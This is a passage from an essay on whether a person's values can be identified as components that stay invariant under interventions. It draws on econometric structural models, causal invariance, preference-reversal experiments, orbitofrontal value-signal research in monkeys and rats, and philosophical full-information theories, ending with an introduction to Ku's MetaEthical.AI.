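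In practice, observers often know roughly what an intervention will do, which limits how much the result can surprise them. Everyone knows that fundraisers show moving films because the films work. When observers don't know, they rely on exclusion restrictions, and even very plausible ones can fail. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, gives the example of the weather in Brazil, which surely doesn't affect Americans' taste for coffee but can still affect their demand, because those who read about a Brazilian frost may stock up before the price rises. Similarly, a bad audit could make a donor expect more appeals from other charities and save money for them, which an observer might mistake for a change in λ.

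### Structure relative to a class of changes

Economists have accepted for decades that "fixed" means "fixed under certain changes". The usual reference is a 1962 paper by Leonid Hurwicz. As Sims reports the definition, an equation is structural if it stays the same under a certain class of interventions. The class matters because many sets of equations can describe the same data. For the supply and demand of a farm product, Sims takes excise taxes as the natural class. A tax separates the price buyers pay from the price sellers receive. The equation linking purchases to the buyers' price still holds, while an equation that mixes buyers' and sellers' behaviour generally does not.

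A different class of interventions can support different equations. Sims mentions work by Daniel McFadden in which the interventions add or remove available goods, which gives a structural meaning to a kind of demand equation. He doubts that anyone will find interventions that do the same for the separate labour supply and consumption equations in large economic models. Both equations describe how households divide up their resources, and their different names are not evidence of two separate mechanisms.

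In his later lecture notes, *Structural VAR's*, Sims (2002) reserves "structural" for Hurwicz's meaning and calls a model "behavioral" if all its parameters can be interpreted in terms of behaviour. Some business cycle models are behavioral without being structural under any interesting intervention. The distinction is useful here because it is easy to forget that w's appealing name, "weight on helping", gives no reason to expect w to stay fixed.

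The philosopher James Woodward made a similar relativity central to causal explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He requires a causal relation to hold only under some range of interventions. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to deform the metal, but the rule still explains what happens with lighter weights. The donor's w could likewise stay fixed through audits and ordinary bad days but change after a bereavement.

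Woodward's position works for springs because an engineer can state the range over which the rule holds without having to single out one range as the right one. Someone who defines a person's values by the criterion has to choose one range as the one that counts. Nothing in Woodward's account of invariance determines which range that is.

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, applies the same idea to robots that learn by acting. He imagines a robot arm that arranges dominoes and then pushes one. If two dominoes stand next to each other, whether the first falls predicts whether the second does. This remains true if the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the row, but not if it puts a barrier between the two. Cohen would call the relation a mechanism only relative to the set of actions that leave it intact. He also complains that existing theories of causation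 give no guidance about which actions should count as interventions.

The causal model itself may also depend on the choice of interventions. Woodward defines an intervention on X, roughly, as an action that affects other things only through X. To check whether an action qualifies, an observer already has to know what causes what. Janzing and Garrido Mejia try to avoid this circularity by starting from a set of *elementary actions*, the simple things that someone can do to the system, and deriving the causal directions from them. In their scheme, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes that relation.

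They illustrate this with a hutch of rabbits, where the two variables are the total food eaten in a day and the food eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while giving them an appetizer changes both, so the amount per rabbit is the cause and the total is the effect. When food is short, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while providing more food changes both, so the total is the cause.

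Another of their examples, closer to psychology, uses two averages, A and B, each over two quantities. The first quantity in A causes the first in B, while the second quantity in B causes the second in A. Someone who changes only the first pair will conclude that A causes B, and someone who changes only the second pair will conclude that B causes A.

"What the donor believes" and "what the donor wants" could be averages of this kind. Perhaps believing that wells save lives makes the donor want to fund wells, while wanting to be invited to a charity's gala makes the donor believe that the charity does good work. An observer who intervenes with audits will then find that beliefs cause wants, while one who intervenes with invitations will find the reverse. The plan to draw the causal model first and then test its components would fail for such a donor, because the model already depends on which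 interventions the observer chose.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that some of their examples are artificial, and they do not think all actions are equally elementary. In one real experiment, a child places a ball on a sloping track and sensors measure its speed at the bottom. Replacing the child with an older one changes the starting positions, and moving the sensors changes how speed depends on position. But changing the speeds while keeping the same relation from speed back to starting position would require making both changes and tuning them to match. This gives a defender grounds for excluding contrived combinations, such as an intervention that raises w and lowers g by exactly offsetting amounts. It does not help with the film or the training, which are both simple to do. Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave it to be settled outside their framework why some actions are more elementary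 than others.

### The absorption argument

Suppose that everyone agrees on the intervention set. The result can still depend on how someone writes the model.

In the donation example, anger halves the emotional gain g from 1 to 0.5 while w stays at 2. Let a be the donor's anger, from 0 for calm to 1 for furious. One description is

g = 1 − a/2 and w = 2

and another is

g = 1 and w = 2 − a

The product g·w is 2 − a in both descriptions, and the donor's choices depend only on that product. The two descriptions therefore predict the same response to every offer, whatever its cost or delay and however angry the donor is.

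Both descriptions have a fixed component, even though w is fixed in only one of them, which makes this look like the identification problem again. In the second description, the rule "2 − a" stays the same when the donor gets angry, and only its input, a, changes. If the component is the rule rather than its current output, it passes the criterion. The criterion was designed to work this way, since its first condition concerns components, not the current values of variables.

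The same trick works for any component m and any intervention set I. Let s describe the person's state in enough detail to show which interventions have taken place, and let M(s) be the number that m has in state s. An intervention changes s, and so may change the output of M, but it doesn't change the function M itself. If choices depended on m, they also depend on M, so M is a value component relative to I, whatever I contains. In the example of the donor who watches the film, M is the function that returns 2 if the donor hasn't seen the film and 3 if they have.

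Stigler and Becker's constant taste for music, combined with a changing stock of skill, has the same form. So does Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function R_π, which never changes once it covers every mood and every piece of news. But the absorption argument works on a single component of an otherwise sensible model and doesn't need a degenerate planner.

Sims gives the closest precedent, though his subject is central banks. A bank follows a rule of the form

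interest rate = α + β × economic conditions + ε

where α and β are numbers and ε stands for the bank's departures from the rule. An economist wants to know what would happen if the bank held the interest rate on some chosen path. The economist can replace the whole rule with the chosen path, keep the rule and pick values of ε that produce the path, or set ε to zero and let α and β vary over time. Suppose, for example, that the rule is 1% plus half of inflation, and inflation is 4%, so that the rate is 3%. To hold the rate at 5%, the economist can write "5%", add a departure of 2 points, or raise α from 1% to 3%.

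Sims observes that all three versions have the same implications for the economy, because each leaves the other equations alone and fixes the same interest rates. He concludes that there is no sharp line between changing an equation, changing a number in it and changing one of its inputs. This doesn't matter for predicting output and prices, which is his purpose, but it is a problem when the question is whether anger changed the donor's values or only an input to them.

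More evidence about behaviour helps a little. Suppose the donor also buys concert tickets. If anger halves the most they will donate but leaves the most they will pay for a ticket unchanged, this suggests that anger affects the concern for helping in particular. If anger halves both, a general loss of emotional gain is the simpler explanation. But this reasoning assumes that g multiplies everything the donor cares about and that w applies only to helping. An observer could always give helping and music separate weights, each with its own dependence on anger.

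The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis does not settle the matter either. It favours descriptions in which few mechanisms change, and in the absorbed description none do. A penalty on complicated functions would exclude a rule with a separate entry for every mood and film, but it would barely penalise "2 − a", which is about as short as a rule can be.

Forbidding components that depend on the person's state, the obvious remedy, would misdescribe many ordinary values. For example, a parent of two children gives more attention to whichever one is ill. The weight on each child changes, but we wouldn't say that the parent's values change with every fever. The parent has one fixed value, care for whoever needs it most, which takes the children's health as input. Absorption describes this case correctly, as it does the case of someone who wants soup when hungry but not when full.

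In many cases, the same behaviour could come from a value or from something that disturbs it. Someone who refuses to help a neighbour after an insult may just be angry, or may believe that people who insult others have less claim to help. The function from insult to refusal could be identical either way. To decide between these explanations, we have to assume which facts a value should respond to and which merely disturb it. That assumption is normative, and we can't get it from the shape of the function. Looking inside the person's brain might show whether anything there corresponds to a stored weight that anger doesn't change, if the brain has such parts at all.

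### Whether a purpose can fix the set

Economists can easily accept that structure is relative to a class of changes, because the policy they are studying determines which class to consider. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) describes a structural relation, in the original sense, as one that is invariant to a class of policies and gives valid forecasts for policies in that class. A ministry planning an excise tax needs relations that survive excise taxes, even if the same relations would break down in a war.

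For a person's values, someone who acts for the person could take the ministry's role. Suppose an assistant manages the donor's monthly gifts. Over a year there will be audits, delayed projects and some bad moods, and the assistant needs to know what about the donor will stay the same through all of them. Nobody plans to show the donor the film or provide the training, so neither belongs in the set of interventions. The assistant's task therefore determines the set, which is news, delay and anger. Applied to that set, the criterion gives w, δ and λ, and nobody chose the set to get that result.

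This is an improvement, but it may make the search for values unnecessary. Heckman draws on a 1953 paper by Jacob Marschak, who noticed that answering many policy questions requires only certain combinations of the underlying parameters, and that economists can often estimate a combination when they cannot estimate its parts. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. The donor's highest acceptable cost is (g·w/λ)·q·δ^t, and at the baseline the combination g·w/λ equals 1. Suppose the assistant must choose between two charities that each ask for 4. The first offers a benefit of 5 after one period, which is worth 4.5 now, and the second offers 6 after three periods, which is worth about 4.37. The first is better, whatever g, w and λ are. To decide whether to give at all, the assistant needs to know g·w/λ, but it can learn this from past choices without finding out which part of the combination is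 a value.

The parts do matter when the donor is furious and tells the assistant to cancel the payment. The combination has fallen to 0.5, and the assistant can predict the refusal, but it has to decide whether to obey. If anger has only muted the donor's feelings, there is a case for waiting until tomorrow. If the donor now cares less about helping, waiting looks more like disobedience. The assistant therefore has to judge which of the two reactions reflects the donor's values, while a ministry only has to predict what people will do.

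Purposes like "advising" are also too broad. An adviser who only forecasts the donor's reactions should treat λ as fixed, since loss aversion will affect next month's choices whether or not it is a mistake. An adviser who is meant to help the donor avoid mistakes should ask what would remain after the training, which would not include λ. Choosing between these roles already requires a view about whether loss aversion is a mistake. Heckman mentions a related ambiguity in judging policies by people's own evaluations. The pain a patient expects from a treatment may differ from the pain the patient then feels, and students may judge schooling differently before and after it. The instruction to "act for the patient" does not settle whether to use the patient's earlier or later evaluation.

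Letting the purpose decide which interventions count also makes a person's values depend on who is asking. A fundraiser can show films and an accountant cannot, so concern for villagers would be one of the donor's values for the accountant but not for the fundraiser. Economists accept that an equation can be structural for one policy and not for another, but it is much stranger for what someone ultimately wants to vary in this way. The problem is worst for a helper with a lot of influence. If the set of interventions includes everything the helper could do to the donor, very little may stay fixed, leaving the helper with nothing to serve. If the set leaves out what the helper ought not to do, the definition becomes circular, because changing the donor's values is surely one of those things.

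Cohen mentions one limit that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, which is to admit only physically possible interventions. But this would still admit brain surgery, so for a person it excludes almost none of the interventions that cause trouble for the definition.

The donor could also choose the set of interventions, for example by saying, "Go by what I would want after reading the audits and sleeping on it, and ignore what I would want after watching a fundraiser's film." This deals with the complaint that an outside observer is imposing values on the donor, and people do give instructions like this to friends, lawyers and doctors. But the instruction is itself a choice, and it comes from the same mixture of beliefs, moods and errors as the donations, so an angry donor might give a different one. This approach works best if such instructions vary less with mood and news than individual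 choices do, which would have to be tested.

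## The view that decisions have no separate value component

The arguments about which interventions to include depend on the assumption that a decision process contains something like the donor's w, a weight on helping that exists before anyone asks for a donation. Some psychologists, economists and neuroscientists doubt that such a weight exists. If they are right, the criterion cannot identify any values, whichever interventions someone chooses.

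### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a smaller chance of a bigger prize. One pair was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
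- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported that they had reproduced the result in a study they had designed to discredit it.

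Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people who name a price for a bet start from the size of the prize, which is also in dollars, and then adjust too little for the odds. People who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. On this account, people construct a preference when someone asks for one, rather than looking up how much a bet is worth to them, and the form of the question affects the result.

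The donor could behave in the same way, agreeing to give 4 when asked yes or no but answering "3" when asked for the most they would give. The first answer fits a weight on helping of 2, while the second implies a weight of about 1.33. The donor's information, the donor's mood and the delay before the benefit arrives are the same in both cases. Rewording the question therefore isn't clearly an informational, temporal or emotional intervention, and an observer who uses only those three kinds could miss the inconsistency. If the observer adds changes of wording to the intervention set, w may no longer count as a value.

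Something could still be fixed despite the experiment's result. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the bets, so a small distortion could reverse how people rank them, and presumably few people would reverse a preference for $4,000 over $4. A defender of the criterion can say that people have a stable concern for money and distort it differently when they price and when they choose. But the defender then has to say which question distorts it less, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

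### Preferences as an observer's summary

A reader of Armstrong's 2020 post on levels of access suggested that a robot's complete source code might contain no variable, function or module that corresponds to preferences. In that case, "preferences" might be only a way in which people interpret the robot. Armstrong agreed that people use preferences to interpret robots and each other, but he thought the concept might still turn out to be a natural one once someone had worked out what it means.

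For example, a cleaning robot could run on a long list of rules, such as "if the battery is below 20%, go to the charger". An observer could predict its movements with an equation that contains a weight on staying charged, but that weight would not appear anywhere in the code. An engineer could change the robot's behaviour only by rewriting rules, and most rewrites would not correspond to any single change in the equation.

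The same reader pointed out that a programmer could also write code that calculates "preferences" and immediately deletes them. So even if we found a number in the code that looked like a value, we would still need to check that the robot's choices depended on it. The criterion's second condition requires this check, which is also a good test for claims about values in the brain.

### Doubts about fixed parameters

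Rust (2014), who estimates structural economic models himself, asks in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* whether the fixed parameters they rely on are a fiction. His main example is stigma. In 1983, Robert Moffitt reported that only 69% of the families eligible for an American welfare programme took part, and showed that the stigma of applying could explain this. In a structural model, stigma is the person's dislike of receiving benefits, so it looks like part of what the person wants.

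But a government can change this stigma. The Reagan administration suggested that many people on disability benefits were impostors, and it audited recipients on a large scale. New applications then fell dramatically. Some people may have stayed away because they expected to be refused, which would be a change in belief. Rust says that his models can explain the full drop only if the stigma also increased. An economist who had measured stigma before the campaign and assumed it would stay fixed would have made the same kind of mistake that Lucas found in older forecasting models.

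Kenneth Wolpin, whose book Rust was reviewing, accepted that some of his own policy predictions would not be credible if a new policy changed the stigma. Heckman replied to Rust that economists also have structural models of how preferences evolve. In such a model, the fixed parameters would describe how a person comes to want things. Rust finds it unclear what those parameters would be, given what is known about brain development, and suggests that some may be genetic. Even if economists found them, they would be poor candidates for values. Someone trying to serve the donor needs to know what the donor cares about, and wouldn't learn that from the genes that shaped the donor's upbringing.

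Rust still thinks structural models are worth building. Petra Todd and Wolpin fitted one to Mexican families who did not receive a school attendance subsidy, and it predicted fairly accurately how families who received it would respond. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used another to redesign the pay of contact lens salespeople, and the company's revenue rose by 9%. These successes suggest that some parameters stay fixed well enough across particular changes, but they don't show that any parameter would stay fixed if someone set out to change it.

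### Value signals in the brain

Finding values in the brain would directly answer these doubts. The best-studied candidate is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes how they measured value. If a monkey is equally likely to take one unit of grape juice or three units of apple juice, a unit of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a unit of apple. Some neurons fired at the same rate whether the monkey chose two units of grape juice or six of apple. Others, called *offer value cells*, responded to the value of one of the juices on offer.

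Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested whether these signals depend on what else is available. They offered monkeys pairs of three juices, A, B and C, dozens of times per session, varying the amounts. The monkeys generally preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. The neurons typically responded to B the same way whether the alternative was A or C, a property called *menu invariance*.

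Menu invariance would explain why choices are usually transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If each juice has the same value on every menu, the juices can be ranked in a single order. Menu invariance also counts against the idea that an option gets its value only from comparison with the options offered alongside it. But the monkeys chose between familiar drinks after long training, while Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants judged unfamiliar bets. Padoa-Schioppa also told the Harvard Gazette that the stability of these neurons could help explain consistency "over the short term".

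Other recordings complicate the result. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, trained two monkeys to associate pictures with different amounts of juice, then showed them the pictures in pairs. Orbitofrontal neurons mainly encoded the value of the more rewarding picture and only weakly encoded the value of the other, even when the monkey was attending to the other one. This suggests that the signal for a picture depends on the picture shown with it, although the monkeys were detecting a change in brightness, not choosing between them. Most choice experiments have offered only two options at a time, as Barretto-Garcia, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2026) note in *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk*. They recorded neurons in monkeys choosing among three offers that varied in flavour, quantity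 and probability.

The signals also change with the range of values on offer. In slides about a study he published in 2009, which covered 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) gives the relation as

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V/ΔV

where V is the value of the juice, ΔV is the range of values on offer, c₀ is a baseline and Δ is the span of firing rates the neuron uses. Suppose c₀ is 5 spikes per second and Δ is 10. For an offer worth 2, the neuron fires 10 times per second if values range from 0 to 4, but only 7 times per second if they range from 0 to 10. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

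So neither the firing rate nor its slope is fixed. The monkey can still value the juices consistently if the rest of its brain corrects for the range. Without that correction, it would overrate juices whose values span a narrow range. Anyone looking for a fixed component would have to consider the neurons and the correction together, since no single signal stays the same.

Even a perfectly stable offer value cell would not correspond to w. In the donation example, the value of the offer is the whole pull of helping, g·w·q·δ^t, which contains a belief, a delay and a mood as well as a weight. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which orbitofrontal activity reflected quantity together with delay, probability or effort. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) shows that bodily state also affects this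 activity. Monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As they consumed more, some rewards lost their appeal faster than others, and the neurons' responses changed with the monkeys' choices. These signals would fail the criterion under almost any intervention that changes how good an offer seems, although a weight that contributes to them could still pass.

### Changing the signals

The recordings show that neural activity correlates with value. To show that choices depend on this activity, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, 2020). Cells for different juices are mixed together, so the experimenters couldn't stimulate the cells for only one juice and used range adaptation instead.

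Suppose the values of juice A range from 0 to 10 and those of juice B range from 0 to 4. A weak current raises the firing of both groups of cells by 5% of their span. This is equivalent to adding 0.5 to the value of A but only 0.2 to the value of B, so the current should make the monkey choose A more often. If B has the larger range instead, the same current should favour B.

Weikang Shi, one of the experimenters, reports the results in a doctoral thesis, *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* (2021). In 97 sessions with two monkeys, at a current of 50 microamperes, the shift in choices correlated in the predicted direction with the difference between the two ranges. The correlation coefficient was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in ranges accounted for only about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions.

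In another experiment, monkeys saw the offers one after the other, and the experimenters applied a current of at least 100 microamperes. Current during the first offer (29 sessions) made the monkeys favour the second. Current during the second offer (25 sessions) made them favour the first and made their choices more variable. The experimenters concluded that the current disrupted how the monkeys valued the offer on the screen and, during the second offer, how they compared the two.

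This is good evidence for the criterion's second condition, at least for trained monkeys choosing between juices. It doesn't address the first condition, because the experimenters changed the signals directly instead of checking whether something stayed fixed after news, a delay or a change of mood.

Shi also looked for the origins of three differences in how monkeys chose when offers came one after the other rather than together. They chose less accurately, favoured the second offer and leaned more towards the juice they generally preferred. The lower accuracy partly reflected weaker value signals. The preference for the second offer was related to neural activity during the comparison, and the stronger lean towards the preferred juice appeared late in the trial. If this is right, some systematic features of choice arise after the brain has valued the options, as they would if there were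 a planner separate from values. However, calling these features biases assumes that choices between simultaneous offers are closer to what the monkey wants.

Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect on rats' choices between goods, and the same group had found none after inactivating the lateral part. The inactivation did disrupt a different task known to depend on the medial region, so the method worked. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that inactivating the lateral orbital area made the relative values of juices erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that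 rats needed both part of the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a deeper region, to make economic decisions, and that activity in the two was strikingly similar. Differences in tasks and species may explain some of the conflict, but value doesn't appear to have a single location in rodents.

According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, animals with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex keep their basic food preferences but are much less likely to switch to another food after eating their fill of one. This suggests that the region adjusts an option's value to the animal's current state, while something elsewhere maintains the animal's ordinary preferences.

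### The case against value signals

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed the usual reading of such results in a 2021 paper, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They doubt that the brain, by default, uses a common numerical scale to choose between options. Activity that rises with value could reflect something else that rises with it, such as attention, arousal or preparation to move. People and animals can also choose without a common scale, for example by comparing options on one feature at a time.

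Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn directly which action to take in each situation. Rewards strengthen or weaken these tendencies during learning, but the animal doesn't calculate how much each option is worth when it chooses. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which looked like a mathematical trick because it outputs a policy regardless of its reward function. Hayden and Niv's version is a serious biological hypothesis in which reward helps build the policy.

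The stimulation experiments make it harder to dismiss orbitofrontal activity as a by-product of choice. Stimulation favoured whichever juice had the wider range of values, which a general rise in arousal would not obviously do. But the current might have strengthened a tendency to choose that juice without acting through anything that could properly be called its value. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded monkeys making cost-benefit decisions and found separate patterns of activity for value and for choice, which is some evidence against merging the two. However, a monkey that has spent months trading one juice against another may have acquired a common scale that it would not otherwise use, so Hayden and Niv could be right about most everyday decisions even if the laboratory results hold.

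*Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* takes a middle position, arguing that the region may represent the expected outcome itself, from which an animal can work out a value when it needs one. The paper bases this on tasks in which animals stop working for a food after it has lost its appeal. This behaviour requires knowing which food is coming, and a stored number for the food's value would not provide that information.

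### A bodily change that reverses a preference

For example, in a study published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats with two levers. When one lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, and when the other appeared, they received a solution much saltier than seawater. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever.

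Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that made them short of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. At the next test, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats immediately approached it, sniffing and nibbling it about as eagerly as they did the sugar lever. They had never tasted the salt while they needed it, so they couldn't have learned that it would now be pleasant.

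This rules out a fixed negative value attached to the lever, as well as a simple version of the direct-learning account, in which the rats had only stored a tendency to avoid the lever. The rats must have combined something they remembered about the lever with the current state of their bodies. In this sense, they constructed the lever's appeal on the spot, as Lichtenstein and Slovic believe people do with bets.

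But the injections made the salt lever attractive because the rats lacked salt. A rule such as "seek sodium when the body is short of it" could have stayed the same throughout, with sodium level as its input. The result therefore counts against fixed values for particular cues, but not against a fixed rule that produces those values.

Proposing such a rule resembles the absorption argument, in which anyone can rewrite a changing weight as a fixed function of the person's state. Here the function has some independent support, because an observer who knew the rats needed sodium could have predicted the change before the test. An entry added to the function afterwards would predict nothing. But the experiment doesn't show that the rule is a value. A rat may have a mechanism that keeps its sodium level within limits without wanting anything more general than the salt it seeks at that moment.

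### Changing one component at a time

Psychologists have a stricter test than this criterion for finding parts of a mental process. Saul Sternberg called it *separate modifiability*. Two parts, A and B, are separately modifiable if one experimental change affects A but not B, and another affects B but not A. To show that w is a separate component by this test, someone would have to show both that w stays fixed when beliefs change and that beliefs stay fixed when w is changed.

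Sternberg could often measure only total response time. Suppose blurring a digit adds 50 milliseconds to a person's response time, and lengthening the list they must compare it with adds 80. If the changes affect two separate stages, one after the other, making both changes should add 130 milliseconds. A different increase would suggest that at least one stage is affected by both changes. Evidence that a change has no effect on a stage is harder to get, because a small experiment can miss a small effect.

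Andreas Voss, Klaus Rothermund and Jochen Voss carried out one of the best tests of this kind in 2004. They used the diffusion model, which describes a quick choice between two answers. Evidence begins at a starting point z and drifts up or down, with random noise, until it reaches one of two boundaries:

change in evidence = v × (time step) + noise

The drift rate v represents how quickly the person extracts information, and the distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. Another parameter, t₀, covers the time everything else takes, including pressing the key. Participants judged which of two colours dominated a patterned square, and the experimenters changed one aspect of the task at a time.

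| Change to the task | Effect on the matching parameter |
|---|---|
| Colours harder to tell apart | v fell |
| Instructions to be accurate | a rose |
| More awkward way of responding | t₀ rose |
| Reward for one of the answers | z moved towards that answer |

Each parameter responded as the model's interpretation required, but the separation wasn't perfect. Instructions to be accurate also raised t₀, so people seemed to take longer over steps outside the decision as well. In 2014, Babette Rae and colleagues reported that telling people to hurry could lower the drift rate as well as the boundaries, so an instruction that seems to target only caution can also change how well people use the evidence.

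The colour-task experiment is probably the best laboratory precedent for finding components by intervening on them. It worked because everyone could agree beforehand on what harder colours or an awkward keypress should affect. Nobody has a similarly uncontroversial way to change only what a person ultimately wants. When one answer earned a reward, what participants wanted appeared in the model as a shift in the starting point, and there was no separate parameter for how much they cared about the money.

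The stimulation experiments come closest to applying Sternberg's test to value. Strong current during the first offer appeared to disrupt valuation without making choices more variable. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that weak current disrupted the comparison of offers without affecting their values. These results suggest that valuing and comparing are separately modifiable in monkeys, although both come from one laboratory and depend on its model of the circuit. The experiments don't divide an offer's value into what the monkey wants and what it believes it will get.

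## The view that values show in how a person would change

Some philosophers would not look for values among the weights that stay fixed, even if every brain contained a separate weight for each thing a person cares about. People change what they want when they learn more or think harder, and they are often right to do so.

A man grows up despising the people in the next valley. He gets a job there, learns that most of what he heard about them as a child was false, and comes to care about them. The weight he puts on their welfare has risen from 0 to 1. Under the invariance criterion, this weight is not one of his values, either before or after the change, because information altered it. Most people would say that he now values his neighbours' welfare and that his earlier contempt was a mistake. Loeb (1995) describes cases in which a later desire seems to be an improvement on an earlier one,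 apparently because of fuller information. Such cases helped popularise the idea that a person's good is whatever they would want if fully informed.

### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt developed a detailed theory of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what a person rationally desires, which he thought psychology could test. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett describes the test, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", although it is narrower than the treatment of that name. The procedure excludes the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive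 this procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if it could not survive.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells one of Brandt's examples. A Harvard professor is weighing a job offer from Los Angeles, and something in his present psychology stops him from preferring it. Brandt tells him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Adrian Piper gives another example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book on rationality. A 20-year-old knows that smokers may be terrified of lung cancer at 60, but 60 seems too far away to worry about. If facts and logic could extinguish the desire to start smoking, losing it would serve the person's later desires.

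Brandt's test resembles the invariance criterion with a single kind of intervention, vivid and repeated information. But the invariance criterion keeps only what a person wants for its own sake both before and after the procedure, while Brandt also counts as rational any such desire that would "be produced" by it. Suppose a donor now wants to help people without water and to outshine a rival. After the procedure, the donor would still want to help people without water, but would no longer care about the rival and would also want to help people with malaria. Only the desire to help people without water is invariant, but the desire to help people with malaria is also rational in Brandt's sense, even though the donor doesn't have it yet.

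The two tests also treat moods differently. If a desire would disappear whenever the person relaxed, it wouldn't count as a value under a test whose interventions include changes of mood. Brandt would ignore this effect, because he doesn't consider relaxation a legitimate influence.

But both tests pass desires that merely resist change. Brandt accepted that some desires learned very firmly in early childhood may resist everything and so count as rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job, would then count as rational. He suggests that it may be more natural to call desires irrational if the facts would alter them, rational if the facts would create or strengthen them, and *non-rational* if the facts would have no effect. On that division, a desire's staying the same doesn't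 count in its favor, because the facts may simply have no effect on it.

Brandt also had to stop his test from excluding too much. Almost any learned liking might weaken a little if people kept reminding themselves how they acquired it. He mentions a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother, and he didn't want to call these irrational.

Sennett's other doubts concern the evidence from therapy. Many of the treatments that change desires present facts to patients while they are relaxed or under hypnosis, so it is hard to tell what effect the facts have on their own. Drugs and conditioning change desires too. Brandt therefore needs a reason other than the success of therapy to give special authority to the changes that facts produce. His reason is that only facts and logic should count in criticising a desire. This is plausible, but it is a normative assumption about which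 influences are legitimate, and he uses it to choose his interventions.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different way to analyze the case of the alcoholic. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. The craving may be equally strong and equally resistant to facts in both, so neither Brandt's test nor the invariance criterion separates them. Frankfurt's distinction separates them by whether the addict endorses the craving.

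Peter Railton combined this idea with full information, defining a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton's account is the only one in a small sample of such theories to use second-order desires. These desires let the informed person act as an adviser. Someone who knew everything might not want to read audits, but could still want their less informed self to read them.

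Some facts may be impossible to learn in advance, though. Rosati (1995) describes full-information theories as relying on knowledge of what it would be like to live each of one's possible lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not learn any other way and can also change what they care about most. If so, no report about parenthood would fully inform a childless person. Becoming a parent might, but the person giving the verdict would then have different concerns. An account based on how people would change therefore has to distinguish changes that reveal a person's values from changes that replace them.

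### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI, which aims to define an ethical goal for an AI system, tries to state this view precisely enough for a computer. Ku introduced it in a 2019 post, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, together with code in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Nobody can run it on a real brain, so it is best read as a definition.

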